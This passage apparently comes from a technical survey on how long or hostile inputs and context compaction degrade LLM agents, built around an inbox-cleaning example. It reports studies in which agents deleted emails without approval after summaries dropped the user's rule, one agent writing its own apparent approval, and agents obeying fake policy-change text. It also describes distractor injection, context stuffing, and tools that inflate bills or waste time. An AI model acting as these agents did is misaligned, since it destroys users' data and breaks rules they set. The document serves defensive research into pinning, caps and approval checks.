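The distractors so far contained no instructions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, added a second task to the input, such as a sum, a logic puzzle or a programming problem, together with an instruction to attend to it. That is a form of prompt injection. For comparison, they also tried ordinary injected commands that came with no problem to solve. They tested six reasoning models on general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, using tools and judging other models' answers. Some of the accuracy figures, in percent, show how differently the tests came out:

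| Model and test | Nothing added | Command only | With a sum | With a programming task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 89.2 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, general knowledge | 84.0 | 1.6 | under 1 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general knowledge | 99.0 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tool use | 49.8 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B, tool use | 55.6 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 36.3 |
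| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool use | 55.3 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 53.5 |

The abstract gives the largest loss as 60%, but DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 88 percentage points on general knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the extra reasoning, but most of the general-knowledge results don't support that explanation. For five of the six models, a bare command did roughly as much harm as a command with a problem attached. The exception, the small DeepSeek-Llama-8B, fell from 63% to 50% with a bare command but to 17% with a programming task. The tool-use results support the explanation better. The bare command barely lowered Qwen-3-8B's score, while the programming task lowered it by 19 points. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 4,000 tokens per tool-use question with the programming task in its input, up from about 350. So the instruction alone seems to be enough to harm performance in some settings,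 while in others the model seems to have to start working on the problem first. Every problem in the experiment came with an instruction, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would start on a puzzle that merely happened to be in an email.

The harm was also easy to miss. The researchers used another model to classify the cases in which a model had been distracted. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's cases, the model worked on the extra task in its reasoning but gave no sign of it in its final answer. A harness that logs only final answers would overlook most of DeepSeek-R1's distracted cases.

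As a defence, Zhang and colleagues trained four open models on several thousand examples of good answers to inputs containing distractors. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on general knowledge with distractors rose from about 4% to 58%, compared with 84% without them. DeepSeek-Llama-8B improved only from 30% to 39%. The training examples used the same kinds of distractor as the tests, so a sender who used a new kind would probably do more damage than these figures suggest.

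They also report that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that software can check, makes models easier to distract. But in their table, as labeled, the model with this training did better with every distractor. The column headings may be swapped, but the claim is best left out until that is settled.

All six models date from early 2025 or before. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far more robust than the rest, losing 9 to 14 points on general knowledge and under 3 on tool use. Most of the other models fell to very low scores on general knowledge.

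### Agent tasks padded to 200,000 tokens

These distractors were mostly short. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied dilution in agents by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks that required several tool calls. The tools simulated real ones, such as web search and social media. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with both harmless tasks and tasks that a model should refuse. The researchers chose the easiest versions, which spelled out each step and named the first tool, so that agents would not fail because of poor planning.

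On the harmless tasks, with random tokens placed after the instructions, the models fared very differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano's score halved, from 80% to 40%, at 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points at the longest padding.
- GPT-5 was stable up to 10,000 tokens, where the researchers stopped because longer runs cost too much.

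The first two declines came much sooner than the size of the context window would suggest. Veseli and colleagues had found that text at the start of the input lost its advantage once the window was about half full. GPT-4.1-nano lost half its score with only a fifth of its advertised million-token window in use, and Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed at about 5% of its advertised two million tokens.

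Since random tokens contain no rival facts or requests, length alone seems able to do this. But content also mattered when Hadeliya and colleagues compared four kinds of padding at the same lengths. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, slightly less well with encyclopedia articles on the task's subject, worse with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks, even though the input included an instruction to ignore them. These descriptions resemble an inbox full of other people's requests. Grok 4 Fast did not show this ranking.

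The researchers ran this comparison only on tasks that a model ought to refuse. A low score on these tasks may mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it declined to, so the ranking is only suggestive.

The same goes for their test of placement, in which padding before the task did less harm than padding after it. They suggest that a model copes better when the instructions are close to where it starts to act. An inbox agent normally has the worse arrangement, with the user's request first and the mail after it. Repeating the request after each batch of mail would be an easy fix, though this experiment didn't try it.

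#### Refusals under padding

Padding also changed how often the models refused. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks it should have refused when there was no padding, and nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from about 80%, but it is unclear how far. Hadeliya and colleagues give about 10% in their abstract, but their results section describes the rate as having halved, which would make it about 40%. Neither figure is safe to quote alone.

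These changes in refusals don't show that GPT-4.1-nano became safer or that Grok 4 Fast became more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano was also failing harmless tasks by then, and the researchers suspect that some of its refusals had nothing to do with safety training. Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so fewer refusals didn't mean that it was carrying out more of the harmful ones.

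It matters more for triage that behaviour which looked settled on short inputs changed in both directions on long ones. A trained tendency to refuse differs from a user's rule about asking before deleting, but a rule that holds in a test with ten emails may still fail with a hundred.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers reached the models through different commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters, and used language models to decide what counted as a refusal. Two of the four models were small or fast versions, and the strongest, GPT-5, was tested least on harmless tasks. The experiment shows that a large advertised context window doesn't guarantee reliable performance, but we can't infer from it where the leading agents of December 2026 would begin to fail.

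### Filling the window to displace instructions

Context stuffing means adding so much text that the agent's instructions fall out of its context window or lose their influence. Cohen (2025) reports in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* that such attacks become effective once a web page fills more than 60% to 70% of the window, with success rising sharply as the page displaces the system's instructions. This claim deserves checking because it offers a convenient threshold.

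Cohen's evidence for this is a single sentence, with no results table, number of trials, model name or window size. The tested agent was an in-house simulation of a browser assistant, and Cohen labels much of the paper's other data as illustrative or projected. The threshold might be right for that simulation, but others can't check it.

A 65% threshold for successful attacks also fits poorly with the paper's own account of displacement, in which text falls out only when the system's instructions, the user's request and the page together exceed the window. In a 200,000-token window, a page that fills 65% leaves 70,000 tokens for everything else. Few agents have instructions that long, so the page would push nothing out unless a long history filled the rest or the harness cut text off early. If attacks do start to succeed at 65%, dilution is at least as likely a cause. The test also paired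 the filler with a hostile instruction, so its success rate would reflect both.

Cohen's proposed remedy is more useful than the threshold. The harness would reserve part of the window for instructions, for example the first 20% and the last 10%, and never let page content into it. With a 200,000-token window, that leaves room for 93 of the 1,500-token emails, and the rule about deleting stays in the window however many arrive. Cohen didn't measure how well this works. Ordinary software can enforce the reserve, so its protection against displacement hardly needs an experiment, but it would not prevent dilution.

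### Inputs that use up time

An agent that completes its tasks correctly can still be useless if it takes too long. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OTora* with agents that shopped, handled email or worked with an operating system. When an agent opened outside content prepared by the researchers, it encountered a demanding reasoning problem and an instruction that affected its later steps. The email agent running on Llama-3.1-70B then took 335 seconds per task instead of 30 and wrote almost ten times as many reasoning tokens, but it completed 96% of its tasks correctly, compared with 95% before. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, reasoning tokens rose about fivefold and the time rose from 17 to 182 seconds.

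Accuracy stayed the same partly because Li and colleagues selected inputs that still let the agent complete the task correctly, reasoning that obvious mistakes would soon trigger a safeguard. Wasteful inputs can also lower accuracy. In the experiment on extra tasks, DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more and made far more mistakes.

The agent spent most of the extra time writing rather than reading, so length explains little of the delay. The problem and the instruction that came with it caused the delay. Unlike with a flood, one such message can be enough to do harm. In the inbox example, where reading a message takes ten seconds, an email that holds the agent up for five minutes takes as much time as 30 ordinary ones.

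The models in the main experiment were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026. The two larger models had bigger increases in reasoning than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so greater ability didn't protect them. It is not known whether current models have learned to drop a pointless problem.

### Inputs that use up money

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied how a hostile tool can raise a user's bill. The tool returned plausible but bloated results that encouraged the agent to call it again. The harness kept each result in the context window, so the user paid for it again at every later step. The same would happen with emails that an agent opens one by one and keeps in its context.

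The researchers ran 243 sessions across six families of models. Among the sessions whose cost they could calculate, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, the median attack about 72 cents, and the most expensive normal session 2.5 cents. These sums are small for one session, but an agent may run thousands.

Their more dramatic figure is 14,293, the largest ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call. The ratio is large because the sessions began with a request of two to ten tokens. An agent that starts with a long system message would show a much lower ratio for the same bill, so the dollar figures are a better measure of cost.

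The attack combines long results, which increase the processing each call requires, with encouragement to continue, which leads the model to make more calls. When Llama-3.3-70B faced the most direct form of the attack, it stopped within two turns in all nine runs, and the ratio averaged only about 23. But stopping varied too much between runs and models to be a reliable limit.

One remedy is to stop resending old results. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with two providers: keeping every result in full, deleting earlier results, or replacing them with short lists of facts extracted by ordinary software. On tasks padded with unneeded material, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other policies. On tasks that depended on earlier results, deleting them led to only 2 successes out of 12 with each provider, while the short lists led to 10 with one provider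 and 11 with the other. The facts were of a kind that software could recognise in advance, so extracting them was easier than shortening an ordinary email.

Most of the attack models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, are no longer current. That matters less for this result than for the others, because the repeated charge comes from how the harness assembles the input. A more capable model might stop sooner, but whatever the harness resends would still be billed.

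### Caps and their side effects

Zhang and colleagues also built limits into the harness. Before every call to the model, it checks how much text the call would contain, how fast that text is growing, how many tool calls the agent has made and how much money the agent has spent. They replayed recordings of 41 attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped every attack at every setting. This is weaker evidence than a test against a live attacker, who could change tactics in response to the limits. The moderate growth limit wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 normal runs.

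Such settings may not suit an inbox. The moderate ones allow at most 20,000 tokens in a single call, so an agent that kept every 1,500-token email in its window would exceed the limit at the 14th email, even without an attack. The growth limit would also stop the agent if it opened ten emails at once, since that adds 15,000 tokens and the moderate setting allows 10,000. The designer has to set the limits for the job, or have the harness clear each email once the agent has dealt with it.

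Spending limits have a similar problem. In a trial of 24 longer tasks with the Mistral Small 4 model, a fixed cap of 10 cents per task let the agent finish only 13. When the harness released more money each time it verified progress, the agent finished 22, and the limit never interrupted a task before it was done. The trial covered only one model and few tasks, but the difference is large.

Li and colleagues argue that no cap can fully solve the problem. A tight budget cuts off legitimate tasks that happen to be hard, and a loose one still lets resources be wasted slowly. Filters and monitors face the same trade-off when the wasteful material is relevant to the task. They support this with reasoning but no measurements, and the Mistral trial suggests that the trade-off can be much milder than a choice between two fixed caps would imply. Even an imperfect cap puts a known limit on the loss.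 Yet few developers seem to have added such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for agent tools and the software that connects them, and found visible signs of at least one of the four safeguards in only 71.

Paying for verified progress requires a good measure of progress. For a programming task, the harness can run tests. For an inbox, the budget would have to depend on something that strangers can't increase, such as progress on the jobs the user asked for. If it depended on the number of messages dealt with, which is the natural measure, each junk email the agent cleared would earn it more money to spend on junk, and a sender could raise the agent's budget by sending more mail.

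## Experiments on summarising old context

When an agent's context window is filling up, the harness can replace the older context with a summary instead of stopping the agent. This is called compaction. During a flood of messages, each batch of mail brings the next summary closer, and each summary could omit the rule about asking before deleting.

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the token count passes a threshold. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud service, gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The test harness of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compacts at 90% of the context window by default. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can wait until only a reserve of tokens is left. An application can also request a summary at any time, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends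 over a fixed threshold.

The harness then gives a model the old context and a prompt to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two such prompts. Anthropic's calls for whatever would help the agent continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. The other, called Pi, which OpenClaw uses, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences the user has mentioned.

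Next, the harness rebuilds the window. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write one arrangement as

(*I*, *m*, last *k* steps),

where *I* is the system message and the task instruction, *m* is the summary, and the last *k* steps stay word for word. Other harnesses keep only the system message and the summary. In that case, the user's first message is gone except for whatever the summary repeats.

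The agent continues from the rebuilt window and can't see what is missing. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary along with the newer material. Developers can't always check the result either, because the summary that OpenAI returns is encrypted.

With a threshold of 150,000 tokens and summaries of about 3,000, the 400 emails would make the inbox agent compact its context four times. Someone who sent twice as much mail would cause about twice as many compactions.

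Summaries also get relatively shorter as the input grows. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise inputs of 2,048 to 98,304 tokens. Over that range, the average summary grew from 981 to 3,015 tokens but fell from 48% to 3% of the input. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length. In a flood of messages, the user's rule therefore has to fit into a summary that grows much more slowly than the mail it covers.

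Chance also affects what a summary keeps. When Cim and colleagues summarised the same input ten times, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% to 34% of the average for inputs of 4,000 tokens, but 43% to 172% for inputs of 96,000. The content also varied more on the longest inputs, so a rule kept in one summary might be missing from another summary of the same text.

### The inbox-deletion experiment

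A report of an agent that had deleted its user's email prompted Wang and colleagues to test this risk. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. An agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to review the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool had no approval step, so that instruction was the only safeguard.

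When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once with the Pi prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 separate runs, each continued with five different phrases. The zero before compaction is therefore 0 of 20 runs, and the results after compaction depend on 20 summaries, only five of which kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%).

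The researchers also repeated the 100 continuations with the rule restated in the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13. In one, it wrote its own apparent approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Restating the rule didn't fully work, for at least two plausible reasons. In the paper's example session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restated rule would have conflicted with a wrong description of the task. New mail also arrived after the reminder and could have weakened its effect, just as earlier mail had weakened the original instruction. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

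### How often summaries keep a rule

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added one of 15 standing instructions to the first user message of a long history. The histories came from chats, agents using tools, and agents doing research. After compaction, another model judged whether the shortened context still contained the instruction. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. The table shows some of the individual rates, in percent.

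| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% is an average over very different methods, two of which don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without those two, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini alone averaged about 50%, even though its histories were 220,000 tokens long instead of 100,000.

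The chats were an especially hard case. Each 100,000-token history joined about 128 separate conversations and contained about 257 user messages, so an instruction from the first message could easily look outdated. An inbox agent, which gets a few messages from its user and many tool results, is more like the other two settings.

In the tool-use setting, the best methods kept about 90% of instructions in histories of 10,000 tokens, and the rate fell as the histories grew. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of instructions from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end, unlike the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle*. Wang and colleagues suggest that later instructions do better because they are closer to the request for a summary, which comes last. A rule that the user typed before the mail arrived is near the start, where the most instructions were lost.

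Emphasising an instruction helped only a little. Calling it important raised gpt-oss-120b's rate with the Anthropic prompt from 9% to 22%, and adding that it applied for the rest of the session raised the rate to 24%. Repeating the instruction up to about ten times helped, but repeating it more than 30 times added little.

### The model that writes the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what agents do after compaction, using seven models and nine workplace tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request to do what the rule forbade. Software checked the agent's final tool call, so the main result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

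No model broke a rule while the full history was in the window. After one compaction, the models broke one in 30% of sessions, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen gave no rule, the models did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rules' effect. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary omitted it, and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it.

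Chen had three models continue from one another's summaries to find out whether the summary or the agent was responsible for the rule being broken. The figures are the percentage of sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. The violation rate varied mostly with the model that wrote the summary, but also with the agent that used it. With the same DeepSeek summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Each combination of agent and summary writer covers only 15 sessions, so small differences mean little.

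A separate test with GLM supports the view that omitting the rule caused the violations. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and 0% of the time when Chen put it back into the same summary. GLM also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause at that size, though it could be at 100,000 tokens.

The 30% figure partly reflects how tightly Chen limited the summaries. In a test of different limits, 88% of rules survived and 7% of sessions had violations when summaries could run to 300 words. With a 15-word limit, 23% of rules survived and 28% of sessions had violations. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. The inbox example also had four compactions, but the sessions are too different for the 78% figure to apply there.

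Two other results matter more for an inbox. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing someone's social security number. "Ask before deleting" is more like the spending limit. The effect also depended heavily on where the rule was. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept intact, but raised them by 50 points when it was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool result.

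Chen also found that hostile text in the material being summarised can bias the summary towards leaving a rule out.

### Why task scores barely change

Given these results, agents work surprisingly well after compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents three kinds of long task: replicating machine-learning research, rebuilding a program from scratch, and training a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse at low thresholds on the research task, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60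 at 260,000 or more.

The program-building task came with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Once a summary had dropped a rule, nothing restored it for the next one. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

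Scores could stay stable while the rules went missing because the agent had saved its code to disk and could read it again after each compaction, but the rules were only in the user's first message, which the summary had replaced. The scores also measured how well the program worked, regardless of whether the agent had followed the rules. When Salle and colleagues gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, average scores fell as the number of compactions rose. But longer runs have more compactions and more time to break a rule, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the drop.

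The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. With a stricter judging model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

The 81% survival rate is far higher than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. They mostly tested small or older models and put each instruction at the start, whereas real users give instructions throughout a session, and many of those describe the product. 17% is probably too low for a leading agent today. For an inbox, the more relevant figure is that over a third of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone were lost.

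### When losing a rule leads to breaking it

A rule missing from the summary does no harm if the agent never has occasion to break it. In the program-building runs, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, they violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that the missing rules caused the violations. Compaction can't have been the main cause for Claude Opus 4.6, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

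The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result looks much milder than Chen's. Each of Chen's sessions ended with a request to break the rule. The agents in the other study could go for long stretches without any reason to break theirs, and half of the dropped instructions in the coding sessions never became relevant again. An agent sorting an inbox for deletion has a reason to break its rule every time it finds a newsletter, so Chen's test and the inbox experiment are better guides to its risk.

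### Pinning and extracting rules

The simplest remedy is pinning, in which the harness stores a rule outside the text it summarises and puts the exact words back after each compaction. Chen found that pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It didn't make agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rules were in an ordinary, uncompacted history. Always keeping the oldest turn also prevented violations, but that only helps with rules given at the start.

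The zero probably overstates how well pinning would work in a long session. In Chen's test, the agent made one decision right after compaction. In the inbox experiment, the agent went on to handle more mail, and 13% of sessions had deletions despite the restated rule. Putting the rule back after each batch of mail as well as after each compaction might help, though neither study tested this.

Pinning also depends on the agent knowing whose instructions to follow. When recent text falsely claimed that the operator had changed the policy, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of sessions. They still broke it in 10% when the rule had a label giving its source. Chen concludes that real policy changes need a channel separate from the text that the agent reads.

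A person or a program also has to pick out the rules to pin. Asking for them in the summarising prompt isn't reliable. Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting instruction, which raised the survival rate in the chats from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, another open model.

A separate extractor did much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list contained 90% of the instructions in the chats, 94% in the tool-use histories and 95% in the research histories.

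Wang and colleagues also tested whether this changed behaviour by asking gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it. In the tool-use setting, it chose correctly 65% of the time with the full history, 54% after ordinary compaction and 96% with the extractor's list. Guessing would give about 50%. For this model, a short summary with the rule attached worked better than the whole history with the rule at the start. Part of the improvement probably comes from the list's position just before the question.

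The extractor suits a flood well because it doesn't read the incoming mail. It takes instructions only from the user's messages, and it looks at the agent's previous reply only to work out what the user is referring to. However much mail arrives, strangers can't crowd a rule out of the list, and they have no direct way to add one of their own. But there are several limits:

- It missed 5% to 10% of instructions overall, and 12% of those about which actions the agent may take, the kind that matters most for deletion.
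- The instructions in the test announced that they applied for the rest of the session. The extractor's prompt tells it to skip doubtful cases, so it might miss a user who only mentions wanting to look at the emails first.
- It adds instructions but has no step for removing them. After the user approves the deletions, the list would still tell the agent to wait.

### Clearing old tool output

A harness can also avoid or delay summarising by deleting old tool results by a fixed rule. Salle and colleagues tested one such method, which keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. It runs only when it can free at least 20,000 tokens. On the research task, agents that used this method with ordinary summaries scored about as well as those that used summaries alone.

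This could work especially well for an inbox, because tool results take up nearly all the context. The agent would hold at most about 60,000 tokens of email at a time. If each cleared email left 50 tokens behind, all 400 emails would leave 20,000. The total of 80,000 is well below the 150,000-token threshold, so the harness might never need to compact, and the user's first message would stay in the window unchanged.

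The agent loses whatever it read but didn't write down, which is why deleting old results worked so badly in the experiment on bloated tool results when later steps depended on them. Compaction poses a similar problem, so UK AISI's harness first warns the model to save what it needs to memory. Clearing also adds some cost. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the provider has to cache the changed text again each time, so clearing many emails at once is cheaper.

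Saving the full history to a file, so that the agent can look up anything the summary left out, didn't improve scores for any model that Salle and colleagues tested. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Saving the history is also an unreliable way to protect a rule, because an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to search for it.

### Training agents to compact

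Developers can also train a model to write summaries that it can work from. The difficulty is that success or failure at the end of a long task says little about any one summary along the way. Jiang and colleagues added a more direct measure, based on the idea that an agent should act the same way after compaction as it would with the full history. For a summary *m*, they add up the difference over every token *t* that the agent then writes:

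*D*(*m*) = Σₜ KL( π(· | short context, *s*ₜ) ‖ π(· | full history, *s*ₜ) ).

Here π gives the model's probabilities for its next token, and *s*ₜ is everything since the compaction. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows the more they differ. The training reward is task success minus a multiple of *D*. Training also teaches the agent to imitate, from the short context, the choices it makes with the full history.

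With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a 32,000-token window, this training method raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on research questions and from 46.8% to 51.1% on programming tasks, compared with training on task success alone. Agents trained this way also made fewer tool calls.

Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether summaries keep rules. In principle, their measure penalises a summary that drops "ask before deleting", because the agent would then act differently. But it counts only what happens before the next compaction, so losing the rule may go unpenalised if no deletion comes up in that stretch. And if the model already ignores the rule in a long history, training it to match that behaviour would preserve the mistake. Better summaries should make the agent more capable, but they don't remove the need for pinning.

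### What the inbox agent must never summarise

The designer can ask whether the agent could retrieve each piece of text again. The agent can reopen an email that is still in the mailbox, so if it summarises a newsletter poorly, at worst it has to reread it. But the user's instructions may exist only in the agent's context. In this example, the user has written perhaps a few hundred tokens, compared with 600,000 tokens of mail, so the harness can keep all of the user's words and doesn't need an extractor to pick out the instructions. An extractor becomes more useful when a conversation is so long that keeping everything the user wrote would take too many tokens.

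The same applies to the user's approvals. Suppose the user agrees to let the agent delete 300 newsletters. If a summary shortens this to "the user approved deletions", the agent may apply it to the other 100 emails. The harness should therefore keep the user's exact reply with the identifiers of the 300 messages. It should also keep a log of completed deletions, written by ordinary software, because the agent may not be able to reread a deleted email.

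Keeping this text word for word ensures that the agent can see the rule, but the agent may still break it, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule show. The delete tool itself should check the list of approved identifiers and refuse to delete anything else. In the inbox experiment, such a check would have stopped the deletions in all 30 sessions, whatever the summary had left out.

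## Formal models of what to read first

An agent that protects the user's rules still has to decide which of the 400 emails to open first and how many to open. Economists and queueing theorists worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed, and their models have exact solutions. But those solutions depend on assumptions about how messages arrive and who labels them, and a hostile sender can break most of those assumptions.

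### Rational inattention

Rational inattention treats information as something a decision-maker buys. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to choices between separate options, such as reading an email or skipping it, and put a price on information instead of a fixed limit. Their decision-maker maximises

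expected payoff − λ × information acquired.

Information means a reduction in uncertainty, which the model measures by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The information acquired is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards, and it is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the decision-maker would have to ask. The parameter λ is the payoff the decision-maker gives up for each unit of information. When λ is zero, they learn everything and pick the best option. When λ is higher, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) explains, they may leave some uncertainty unresolved because they would give up more payoff by learning more than they would gain.

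The best strategy turns out to have a simple form. If option *i* has a true payoff of *v*ᵢ, the decision-maker chooses it with probability

*p*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/λ).

Here *p*ᵢ is how often they choose option *i* across all the cases they might face. It depends on their prior beliefs and on λ, but not on the true payoffs in the case at hand. Economists call this kind of formula a logit. Options with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen, but never certain to be, and as λ rises the choice depends less on the true payoffs and more on prior beliefs.

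Suppose 10% of an agent's emails matter. Reading one that matters gains 5 points, reading one that doesn't loses 1, and skipping an email scores nothing. Solving the model at four prices gives:

| Price of information (λ) | Chance of reading an email that matters | Chance of reading one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 6% |
| 2 | 72% | 11% |
| 4 | 26% | 7% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

At a price of 6, the best policy is to ignore the inbox completely. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes the general pattern, in which some options get a probability of exactly zero and the decision-maker never considers them, however good they are in a particular case.

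A flood of messages can also make the agent stop reading, even if the price stays the same. At a price of 2, reading stops being worthwhile once fewer than 3.4% of emails matter. If 10% matter at first, a sender could push the share below that threshold by adding enough junk to triple the total volume. The agent would then be right to stop reading, even though it still had spare capacity.

A sender can also gain attention by sending copies of a message. Matějka and McKay proved that a decision-maker ignores duplicates if they know beforehand that the options have the same payoff. Otherwise, each copy counts as a separate option. If ten reworded versions of a request each look no different at first from one genuine request, and each is worth just as much, together they will get ten elevenths of the choices. Removing duplicates before the agent reads anything therefore protects it, but recognising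 a reworded duplicate also takes attention.

The model fits an inbox agent imperfectly. According to the review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), the theory assumes that people can't process everything but can choose exactly which pieces of information to attend to, whereas an agent that opens an email takes in all of it. Entropy also measures how much the reader learns, not how much they read, so a 50,000-token email that settles one yes-or-no question requires no more attention in the model than a one-word reply. Simon's measure, the recipient's time, would reflect the difference in length, as does a provider's bill.

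*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) discusses a further criticism, that entropy doesn't reflect how alike two possibilities are. In a model based on entropy, telling a real invoice from a careful imitation takes as much attention as telling it from a holiday photo. This is a serious omission for message triage, since look-alikes did by far the most damage in Lee and colleagues' test on questions about documents.

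### Deciding what to keep in the window

Rational inattention covers what to learn, but an agent also has to decide what to carry with it. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, modelled the file of instructions that many coding agents load at the start of every session. A file *S* has the value

*R*(*S*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *q*ᵢ(*S*) − κ *C*(*S*).

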